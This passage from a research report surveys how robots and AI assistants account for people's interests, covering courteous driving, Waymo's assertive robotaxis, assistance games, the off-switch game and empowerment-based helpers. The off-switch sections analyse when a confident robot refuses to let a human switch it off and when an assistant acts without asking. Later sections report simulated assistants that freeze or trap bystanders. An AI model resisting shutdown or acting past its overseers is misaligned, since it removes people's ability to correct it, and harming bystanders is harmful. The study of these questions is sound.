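In the oddest case, an obstruction forced the robot car to borrow an oncoming driver's lane. A courteous robot car waited for her. When another car was following and λ was high enough, the robot car first reversed to stop that car from getting in her way. The score counted only her inconvenience, so it did not penalise blocking the car behind. Sun and colleagues say this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an open problem.

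Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They took recordings of 153 lane changes on a Californian motorway, used 100 to fit two cost functions, one with the term and one without, and tested both on the other 53. The function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This supports the idea that people consider each other, although leaving room also protects a driver from being hit from behind. They add that a courtesy weight copied from human drivers might not be the one we want in a robot car.

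The term also relies on the car knowing how much braking lowers her score. If braking lowers it by 3 but the car estimates 1, the car will not yield until λ exceeds 3.

A robot can consider the other driver without slowing itself down. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) had 21 people share a simulated two-lane road with a self-driving car. The person and the self-driving car each had to merge into the other's lane. The researchers tried six settings of a "selfishness factor", which controls how much the self-driving car considers the other driver's reward. Both cars merged faster when the factor balanced the self-driving car's reward with the other driver's.

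### Assertive robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars less deferential. In an interview for NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the journalist Katherine Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to always let the other go first. By late 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco that reached the stop first was more likely to take its turn.

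Waymo made this change deliberately. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic, because cars that are too passive disrupt it. David Margines, another Waymo director, said an assertive car is also more predictable, because it does what other drivers expect (SFist, 2025). This fits the crossing game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, where clear early signals about who would go first were a sign of good outcomes.

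People also learn to take advantage of a car that always yields. Once drivers know that a Waymo will wait, their best response is to go, even if the Waymo arrived first.

People had mixed reactions to the cars. One frequent passenger told Bindley that she now found them as good as an Uber driver at getting through the city centre. A Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he was clear of its front. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, though the company says it designs the cars to follow the rules of the road.

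Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That figure doesn't show whether its assertive cars are safer than its deferential ones, because it only compares its cars with human drivers. Margines said the more human style had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

Someone watching Waymo's cars could not tell whether the company had changed the cars' predictions about people or the weight they give to people's convenience, because either change can make a car start pushing in. In the merge example, a car with no courtesy term starts pushing in when its estimate of the chance that the other driver will brake rises from 85% to 90%. A car that is certain she will brake starts pushing in when its courtesy weight falls from 2 to 1/2.

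In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. These problems may have nothing to do with assertiveness. But when an officer waves cars through a junction, the officer's actions should decide what the car does, even if it had planned something else.

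### Letting the person's moves shape the robot

Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people each worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of points by the shortest route. One version of the robot planned the best route for both of them at the start and kept to its share, so a person with a different route in mind had to work around it. Another version updated the joint plan each time the person reached a point. Teams with the robot that updated its plan finished significantly faster, and people preferred it. Both robots had the same goal as the person, so the difference came from who adapted.

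A robot can also act in order to find out what it should adapt to. The car in Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, does not know at first whether a driver is attentive or what her driving style is. It inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go through. The earlier poster gives the reward for such probing:

reward = (uncertainty about the driver before − uncertainty after) + λ × reward for reaching the goal

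Here λ sets how much the goal matters compared with learning about the human. The car learned more this way than by watching passively. This also gives it a reason to edge towards people just to see what they do.

Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, reward the robot directly for being open to influence. They use transfer entropy, a measure of how much one party's past helps to predict another's next move. Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The transfer entropy from human to robot is the uncertainty about the robot's next action given only its own past, minus the uncertainty that remains once the human's past is known as well:

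*T* = *H*(robot's next action | robot's past) − *H*(robot's next action | robot's past, human's past)

The robot's reward is then

reward = task reward + φ × *T*

where a positive φ encourages the robot to let her moves affect its own, and a negative φ discourages this. The calculation needs no model of what she wants.

Suppose the driver eases off half the time, and the robot car merges when she does and waits when she doesn't. Without knowing what she did, we would put the chance of a merge at 50%, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing what she did removes all of that uncertainty, so *T* is 1. If the car follows this rule only 90% of the time, *T* falls to about 0.53. A car that always merges has a *T* of 0, and so does one that decides by tossing a coin, because knowing what she did doesn't help us predict what the car will do.

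A car that does the reverse, merging when she keeps her speed and waiting when she eases off, also has a *T* of 1, because transfer entropy measures only how much the robot responds to her. Whether the response is good for her depends on the task reward and on what the robot learns from it.

### The corridor game

Jiang and colleagues trained agents in a corridor game on a grid with 11 rows and 5 columns. Two players start at opposite ends and move forward one row per turn, choosing to go left, straight or right. Each has a randomly assigned goal, to meet the other player or pass them, and doesn't know the other's goal. If the goals match, the players succeed or fail together. If they differ, one player wins and the other loses.

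An agent received 10 points for achieving its goal and −10 for failing, plus the transfer-entropy term with φ set to 10, 0 or −10. In the table, these are the positive, zero and negative agents. Each figure is an average over six training runs.

| Pair of agents | Success when goals match | Share of wins when goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and positive | 91.7% | 50% each |
| Zero and positive | 77.0% | Zero 63%, positive 37% |
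| Positive and negative | 65.5% | Positive 43%, negative 57% |
| Zero and zero | 63.5% | 48% and 52% |
| Zero and negative | 51.4% | Zero 51%, negative 49% |
| Negative and negative | 49.7% | 50% each |

Pairs of agents trained to accept influence almost always coordinated, while pairs trained to resist it did no better than two players moving at random, who succeed together 50% of the time. Rewarding agents only for being certain of their actions, given what the other had done, made little difference, so the benefit seems to require actions that depend on the other player.

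When the players' goals conflicted, the positive agent lost 63% of rounds to a zero agent, presumably because its reactions were easy to read and exploit. Jiang and colleagues see this as a good trait in a robot, because they think a robot should give way to a human when their goals conflict. The positive agent was altruistic only in effect, since its reward had no term for the other player's success.

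The results differ with partners that follow fixed rules. The researchers paired trained agents with three such partners, which moved towards the agent if they wanted to meet and away if they wanted to pass. The partners differed in whether they also knew the agent's goal and used it to predict its next move. The table gives the success rates when the goals matched.

| Rule-based partner | Positive agent | Zero agent | Negative agent |
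|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the agent's current position | 73.6% | 43.1% | 69.8% |
| Knows the agent's goal 80% of the time | 76.4% | 44.5% | 69.1% |
| Always knows the agent's goal | 69.9% | 44.2% | 59.8% |

The negative agents did far better than the zero agents and, with two of the partners, nearly as well as the positive ones, so resisting influence does not simply make an agent harder to work with. Perhaps an agent that responds little to its partner is easy for the partner to adapt to, but when two such agents are paired, neither adapts. That would not explain why the zero agents did worse than chance. They may have learned habits that suited only the partner they trained with.

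Jiang and colleagues also note that two of the rule-based players could in principle succeed together every time if they used identical settings. Coordination therefore does not require a positive term, and simple rules can do better when both sides share them.

### People in the corridor

In a virtual version of the game, 26 people each played 100 rounds against a positive, a zero and a negative agent. When the goals matched, the odds that a person succeeded with the negative agent were 0.80 times the odds with the positive one (*p* = 0.022). At that ratio, someone who succeeded in 60% of rounds with the positive agent would succeed in about 55% with the negative one.

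The effect was much weaker than in simulation, where the same odds ratio was 0.44. No other comparison was statistically significant. People did not do detectably better with the positive agent than with the zero agent, whether the goals matched or conflicted, and their survey answers about the three agents did not differ significantly either. The study therefore gives some reason not to train a robot to resist influence, but little evidence that adding a positive term improves on an ordinary reward.

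The researchers then put the positive and negative agents on a Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot, in a corridor 2.5 metres wide. The robot tracked people's legs with a laser scanner, and 21 people walked 80 rounds with each agent. When the goals matched, the odds ratio was 0.81, almost the same as in the virtual game, but with fewer people and rounds the result fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). When the goals conflicted, the researchers detected no difference (*p* = 0.51). Jiang and colleagues write that people competed slightly better against the negative robot, although their reported odds ratio of 0.93 is slightly in the opposite direction.

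The physical trial was also harder to control. People could move faster than the robot. Some may have stopped at a comfortable distance and thought they had met it, while the system recorded a pass. Participants also had to walk 160 rounds in about an hour and a half. The zero agent was not included, so the trial could not show whether the positive term is better than no term.

### The same term on a motorway

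For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues trained a simulated car on a three-lane motorway where standard mathematical driving models controlled the other vehicles. The car's ordinary reward was for matching the speed of other traffic, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. The team varied the weight on transfer entropy from −10 to 10 in steps of 2 and trained the car 30 times at each setting.

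With a positive weight, the car drove faster, left shorter gaps and had more collisions. Transfer entropy was higher when other vehicles were close, since a car on an empty road has no other vehicles to respond to. The car could therefore earn more reward by seeking out traffic. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may have driven up behind other vehicles to make them change lanes, much as Fisac and colleagues' car did. That car did so to get past the driver, while this one was rewarded for letting other vehicles affect it.

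As the weight went below zero, the car at first became slower and more cautious and left larger gaps. Below about −4, however, collisions rose again, probably because the car had begun to ignore the vehicles around it. The ordinary reward changed little for weights between about −2 and 2. Beyond that range it dropped, faster on the positive side. In the corridor, the players meet whatever they do, so an agent can raise its transfer entropy only by responding more. A car on a motorway can also raise it by creating more encounters, each of which could end in a crash.

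Jiang and colleagues conclude that designers must choose the term's weight to suit the setting, making it positive where interaction is useful and perhaps negative where it is dangerous. They also suggest calculating transfer entropy for specific rewards instead of for behaviour as a whole. A designer might then be able to encourage a car to respond to a driver who wants to merge without also encouraging it to seek her out.

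## Serving a person whose preferences are unknown

A robot can respond to a person without a model of what she wants, but it cannot give weight to her payoff without knowing what it is. In the shell game, the programmers had decided in advance what the player wanted.

Researchers have developed two ways to avoid that decision. In an assistance game, only the person knows the reward, and the robot treats her choices as evidence about it. In the other approach, the robot keeps as many options open to her as possible without guessing her goal.

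### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward at every step:

*R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; *g*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a*_H and *a*_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and *g* is the human's goal or preferences, which she knows. The robot is given the reward as a function of *g* and the starting probability of each possible *g*, but it has to infer *g* itself from her actions.

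The robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It does not adopt her tastes as its own. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to program either behaviour. In one example, the two make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. On her own turn, two paperclips would be worth the most, at 1.04 compared with 1 for one of each. But a robot that began with every preference equally likely would then conclude that she probably likes paperclips much better, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she gives up the extra 0.04 and makes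 one of each, the robot concludes that she values them about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

Many methods for inferring preferences assume that people act as they would if the robot were not there. The example shows why a sensible person might act differently when it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in a simulated navigation task. A demonstration that took the best route showed the robot where the highest reward was but little else, while one that passed through both high-reward areas gave it a better estimate of the rewards across the whole map.

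They also proved that, to play as well as possible, the robot needs only the current situation and the probability it currently gives each goal, not a memory of everything that has happened. Finding the best strategy is very hard in all but small games, and the proof assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand.

### When it pays to ask

A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a single decision. The robot is considering an action, and the person knows what that action is worth to her but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives her the chance to switch it off.

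Suppose the robot's action is worth +4 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −5.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to her | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 | 2.4 |

The robot defers because the human's decision carries information that it lacks. It needs no separate rule about obedience and places no value on being switched off. If the robot shares her reward and she makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad for her.

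People do make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she allows the good action only 1 − *e* of the time and lets the bad one through *e* of the time. Deferring is then worth

2.4(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*

This falls below 0.4, the value of acting at once, when *e* is above about 45%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula, which allows any belief about the action's value and different error rates for good and bad actions. The value of deferring also depends on the kind of error. In this example, it is 0.4, the same as not asking, if the person approves everything, and 0 if the person refuses everything.

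A person can be wrong nearly half the time and still be worth asking only because the robot is so unsure. With the same payoffs and a more confident robot, the limit drops quickly:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
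| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is 99% confident and wrong will also refuse to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that if a person sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of her preferences will not leave the decision to her.

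A fixed error rate is probably too pessimistic about large stakes. Under Boltzmann choice with a reliability of 1, she would allow an action worth +4 about 98% of the time and one worth −5 less than 1% of the time, so deferring would be worth 2.34, almost as much as with a faultless human. For this kind of human, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula:

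advantage of deferring = σ² × *m* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, *m* measures how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore favours deferring only to the extent that her approval depends on the action's value.

A designer could make the robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make the robot less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding uncertainty beyond that point reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it became worse at picking one to propose.

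### When the robot knows something she does not

The off-switch result assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained is written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

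| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on the old version, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. So the best policy sometimes involves not asking her, even though the assistant shares her goals completely and she reasons perfectly.

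If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the human more information, or the robot less, makes the robot defer less often under the best joint strategy. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

These models also assign no penalty to asking. In the earlier example, if an interruption lost her more than 2 points, the robot would do better to act at once, even if she never made a mistake. A household robot that asked about every cup would soon reach that threshold.

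### Building a house the assistant cannot see

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a player in the video game Minecraft builds a house from a plan shown as a transparent overlay. An assistant works beside the player but can't see the plan. Both receive +1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 for each mistake.

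A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for its own correct blocks, which helped a little. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. By this report's definitions, the change makes an altruistic assistant self-maximising.

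AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. It separates predicting from acting. One part of a neural network estimates which block belongs in each position of the finished house, and another predicts what the player will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and picks the most promising action.

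The assistant needed a simulated human to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. The table gives one model of each main kind, measured when building alone. A lower prediction error means the model assigned higher probabilities to what real people did.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
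| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates recorded players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-maximising model, which approximates Boltzmann choice, was far too fast and predicted people poorly. Assistants trained with models of this kind did worst when the researchers paired them with the other simulated humans. The imitators predicted people well, but their small errors accumulated and slowed them down. The researchers chose the model that combined imitation with planning, which they had built from only 18 recorded games by five people.

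With this simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate first simulated players and then a human expert assistant cut them only to 241.

After a practice round, sixteen people each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with an expert human assistant. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, it removed the rest.

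This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a large task, even with an imperfect human model. But the players had an exact plan in front of them. Someone tidying a kitchen may not know what she wants until she sees it, in which case the robot has no fixed *g* to infer.

### People who teach and robots that interpret

AssistanceZero learned to respond to a fixed model of a player, but in the paperclip example the person chose her action partly for what the robot would learn from it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what a robot can miss if it ignores the possibility that a person is choosing actions this way.

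In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. One block already stands on top of another. The person will add a block, and then the robot will add the last one. For the wide shape, both new blocks go at the side. For the tall shape, one goes at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out only 20% confident of that. She puts a block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes she builds as if she were alone, reasons that she would certainly do this for the wide shape and would do it half the time for the tall one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the wide shape becomes

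0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. So nothing she does can get her the shape she wants. This happens whenever the robot's initial confidence in the wide shape is below 1/3, and assuming that she is more rational does not help.

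An interpreting robot expects her to choose her block with the robot in mind. Someone who wanted the tall shape could put a block on top, which would remove all doubt and put her at no disadvantage. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, and completes it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for optimal play in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling puts the person at no disadvantage. The calculation takes about as long as it would if the robot already knew the goal. Their result does not apply when one action is the best signal for several goals.

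The weak point is the assumption that real people teach like this. Suppose the starting confidence is still 20% and people want the wide shape 20% of the time. The table shows how often each robot completes the right shape.

| | Literal robot | Interpreting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses her block as a signal | 80% | 100% |
| Person builds as if alone | 80% | 60% |

The interpreting robot does worse with people who are not signalling, because someone who wants the tall shape may happen to start at the side. It does better overall only if more than half of people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of objection by arguing that an interpreting robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, since they can now get either shape. That is true for someone who has learned to start on top when she wants the tall shape. They tested the method by calculation,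 not with people, so how quickly a newcomer would learn this is unknown.

The two could also develop a convention through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person's preference can change from round to round. The assistant sees only her action and then the reward that both receive. With just ten possible preferences and ten actions for each party, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies, too many to try them all. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods that guarantee a good result. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The exact fraction is 1 − 1/*e*, where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718.

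They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false. This is a worst-case limit, and many ordinary tasks are probably easier. But the guarantee holds only if the human also follows a learning algorithm, so it is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast of how well people and robots will work together.

### Keeping her options open

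If inferring a person's goal is so difficult, a robot might help without trying. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, train a helper to increase the choice available to another agent, the "leader". They measure choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after *n* steps.
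- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps, which also takes account of how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The helper maximises the sum of the leader's choice over time, giving less weight to later choice. It does this because most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and others that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals is to keep more options open. Choice is therefore a reasonable guide when the helper knows nothing about the leader's goal, but maximising it may not help a particular leader.

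Suppose a corridor has six cells in a row, with a door between the second and third. The person stands in the second cell, and at each step she can stay or move one cell. The door is open only while the robot stands on a switch. In three steps, she can end up in either of two cells if the door is closed, or any of five if it is open. A robot that maximises discrete choice therefore stands on the switch, whatever she wants on the other side.

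The entropy measures also depend on what she is likely to do. Suppose that when the door is closed, she is equally likely to stay or step back.

| Measure of choice | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice, three steps | 2 cells | 5 cells |
| Immediate choice, if she picks any available move at random | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Immediate choice, if she walks through an open door 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |

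In the last row, she badly wants to go through the door, so her next move is easy to predict when it is open. When it is closed, she dithers in front of it and her immediate choice is higher. A robot that considered only her immediate choice would therefore keep the door shut, even though she wants to use it.

Empowerment is a related measure of how much the person's own actions determine what happens. It is the largest possible mutual information between her actions and the later state, where mutual information is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If she were on an icy floor and might slide into any of several cells whatever she did, her entropic choice would be high but her empowerment close to zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues prefer their measures because a robot can estimate them by watching, while estimating empowerment requires knowing which actions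 she can take and being able to simulate their effects.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to assistants that complete a programmer's code. It trains them to write code that is highly predictable to a language model, where the programmer has few real decisions to make, and to stop where the code becomes less predictable. The programmer can then spend her time on design, and the assistant never has to infer what the program is for.

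### What the choice-maximising helpers did

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested helpers in small grids where a simulated leader had learned to go to an apple. In one grid, the leader could reach the apple only if the helper used a switch to hold a door open. Helpers held the door open if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choice. Those that looked only a short way ahead did nothing useful.

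In another grid, the apple lay in a dead end and the leader needed no help to reach it. A far-sighted helper kept out of the way. But a helper with a short horizon and a high weight on later choice stood in the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, because the leader would have had fewer places to go from inside the dead end. An earlier method based on empowerment also blocked the entrance at two of the three horizons tested.

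In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. The leader first learned to forage with a cooperative partner. Franzmeyer and colleagues then paired it with a new helper that was rewarded only for how much immediate choice the leader had, not for apples. The leader collected about as much as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice learned to shield it from its pursuers, which caught it less often than when the helpers shared its reward. The researchers suggest that choice gave the helpers feedback at every moment, whereas the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

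The leader was more successful when it had more choice. In foraging, its immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner, and it earned 94% of the available reward. With a partner that moved at random, those figures fell to 19% and 4%. But both games reward freedom of movement, so they are favourable tests. The researchers also calculated the helpers' reward in both games directly from the leader's policy. A robot helping a person would not have access to her policy and would have to estimate how likely she was to make each possible next move.

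### More options, worse outcomes

Choice measures give a useless option the same weight as a vital one. Suppose the robot can hold open only one of two doors. One leads to an empty hall with six cells, and the other to a small cupboard where the person keeps her medicine. A robot that maximises discrete choice opens the hall door, even if she is pulling at the cupboard door. A robot playing an assistance game would treat the pulling as evidence that she wants the cupboard open, and would open it.

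Some options are harmful. A robot that maximised the number of places a toddler could reach would open the stairgate, unless it looked far enough ahead to predict that a fall would leave the child with fewer options later. An adult may also want fewer options, for example when she asks a friend to hide her cigarettes.

Even real influence over the environment may be of no use to her. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) discusses an objection that earlier researchers raised about assistive interfaces. If someone randomly rearranges what the keys do, each key still has a distinct effect, so the user's commands carry as much information about the next state as before. However, she cannot make the device do what she wants until she has learned the new layout.

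The assistance game assumes a roughly correct account of how a person's goals lead to her actions, while choice maximisation assumes that freedom helps her achieve those goals. The second assumption is easier to satisfy when the robot has just met her, but relying on it becomes more wasteful as the robot gathers evidence about her actual goal.

### The bystander

A robot can serve its user well and still harm someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this by putting a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. The assistant learned to help only the user, either by inferring the user's goal or by maximising the user's empowerment.

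The researchers say the assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acts at random would. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
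| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, and in many layouts the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant. Rates near 50% are therefore weak evidence of a systematic bias against the bystander, but the 96% rate is much stronger evidence. In the layout the researchers examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, which may have removed the reason to freeze it.

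Assistants harmed other bystanders in less obvious ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because the user never needed to go there. None of these assistants had an objective that included a term for harming the bystander.

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes an objective that preserves the power of many people at once. It considers the goals people might have instead of guessing their current ones, and combines individuals using methods from social choice theory. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler version, training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only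 assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The sum weighted both people equally, and the researchers say there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

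## Testing whether a robot ignores its partner

People often complain that a machine ignores them. An experimenter can turn that complaint into a test by changing only what the person wants or chooses, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the robot's action changes. In symbols, the robot ignores her in situation *s* if

P(*a* | *s*, *h*) = P(*a* | *s*, *h*′)

for every action *a* and every pair *h* and *h*′ of things she might want or choose. Each action is then exactly as likely either way.

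Transfer entropy, the measure from the corridor experiments, also measures how much a robot's actions depend on a person's, but researchers calculate it from records of what both of them did, which can be misleading. For example, a driver and a robot car may both stop whenever a traffic light turns red, so her stopping predicts the car's stopping even if the car ignores her. To rule this out, researchers have to ask her to stop at random moments on a clear road. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) proposes a measure based on a similar intervention for agents that send each other messages. The experimenter changes one agent's message and calculates how much the other agent's action probabilities shift, accounting for anything else that could affect the action.

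### Missing information or missing weight

A robot can respond to what a person does and still ignore what she wants. In the corridor game, a self-maximising robot gives way if it expects her to push ahead. If she is late for a train, getting past matters far more to her, but the robot will act the same way if its forecast of her move stays the same. The experimenter therefore has to say whether the test changed what she wanted or what she did.

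Some robots ignore a person because they lack information, while others have the information but give it no weight. A robot whose camera doesn't cover her side of the room acts the same way whichever door she takes. The self-maximising robot in the shell game predicted which button the human would reach, but walked to the correct one regardless. An onlooker could not tell these two kinds of robot apart, but the first needs a better sensor or human choice model, and the second needs a different score. The experimenter can distinguish them by supplying the missing fact, such as which door she will use. If the robot's action then changes, it had lacked the information.

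If the robot's action stays the same when its partner has more to lose, it may still give her payoff a little weight. Suppose the robot gains 2 points by going first, its partner loses *L* points, and the robot gives her payoff a weight of 0.1. It lets her go first only if 0.1*L* is more than 2, so *L* must be above 20. A test with *L* = 10 would wrongly suggest that the robot ignores her. It is safer to keep raising *L* until the action changes or the loss becomes absurdly large.

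A change of action doesn't prove that a robot is cooperative, since the aggressive robot in the shell game also changed its action when the human changed direction.

### A maze where the right partner varies

A good test needs situations in which the robot's best action depends on what the person does, because otherwise even an attentive robot won't change its behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, built such situations into a small maze. A language model controls one figure and a person controls another, and the team wins as soon as either reaches the exit. Only one figure moves per turn, and the model decides whether to move its own or let the person move hers, with or without a recommended direction.

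The researchers started the model's figure two steps closer to the exit than the person's, two steps farther away, or at the same distance. They also measured how often each model could solve such mazes alone. Each percentage in the last three columns comes from 40 games.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | First move given to human: model closer | Level | Human closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
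| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Averaged over the three conditions, Command R gave the human the first move 42.5% of the time, compared with about 28% for the other models. That average makes it the most collaborative of the four, but it involved her no more often when she was closer than it did on average in the other two conditions. The three capable models took the first move themselves when her help had no value and usually involved her when it did. Whenever a model gave her the first move, it also recommended a direction.

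The design does not fully separate the effect of the human's position from that of the model's own distance to the exit. When the figures were level, each was five steps from the exit. When the human was closer, the human was still five steps away and the model was seven steps away. A model that asked for help whenever its own route was long would make much the same first moves as one that compared the two routes. Starting both figures seven steps away would separate these explanations. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, so the trial is weak evidence of how models work with ordinary users.

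### Five partners in a catching game

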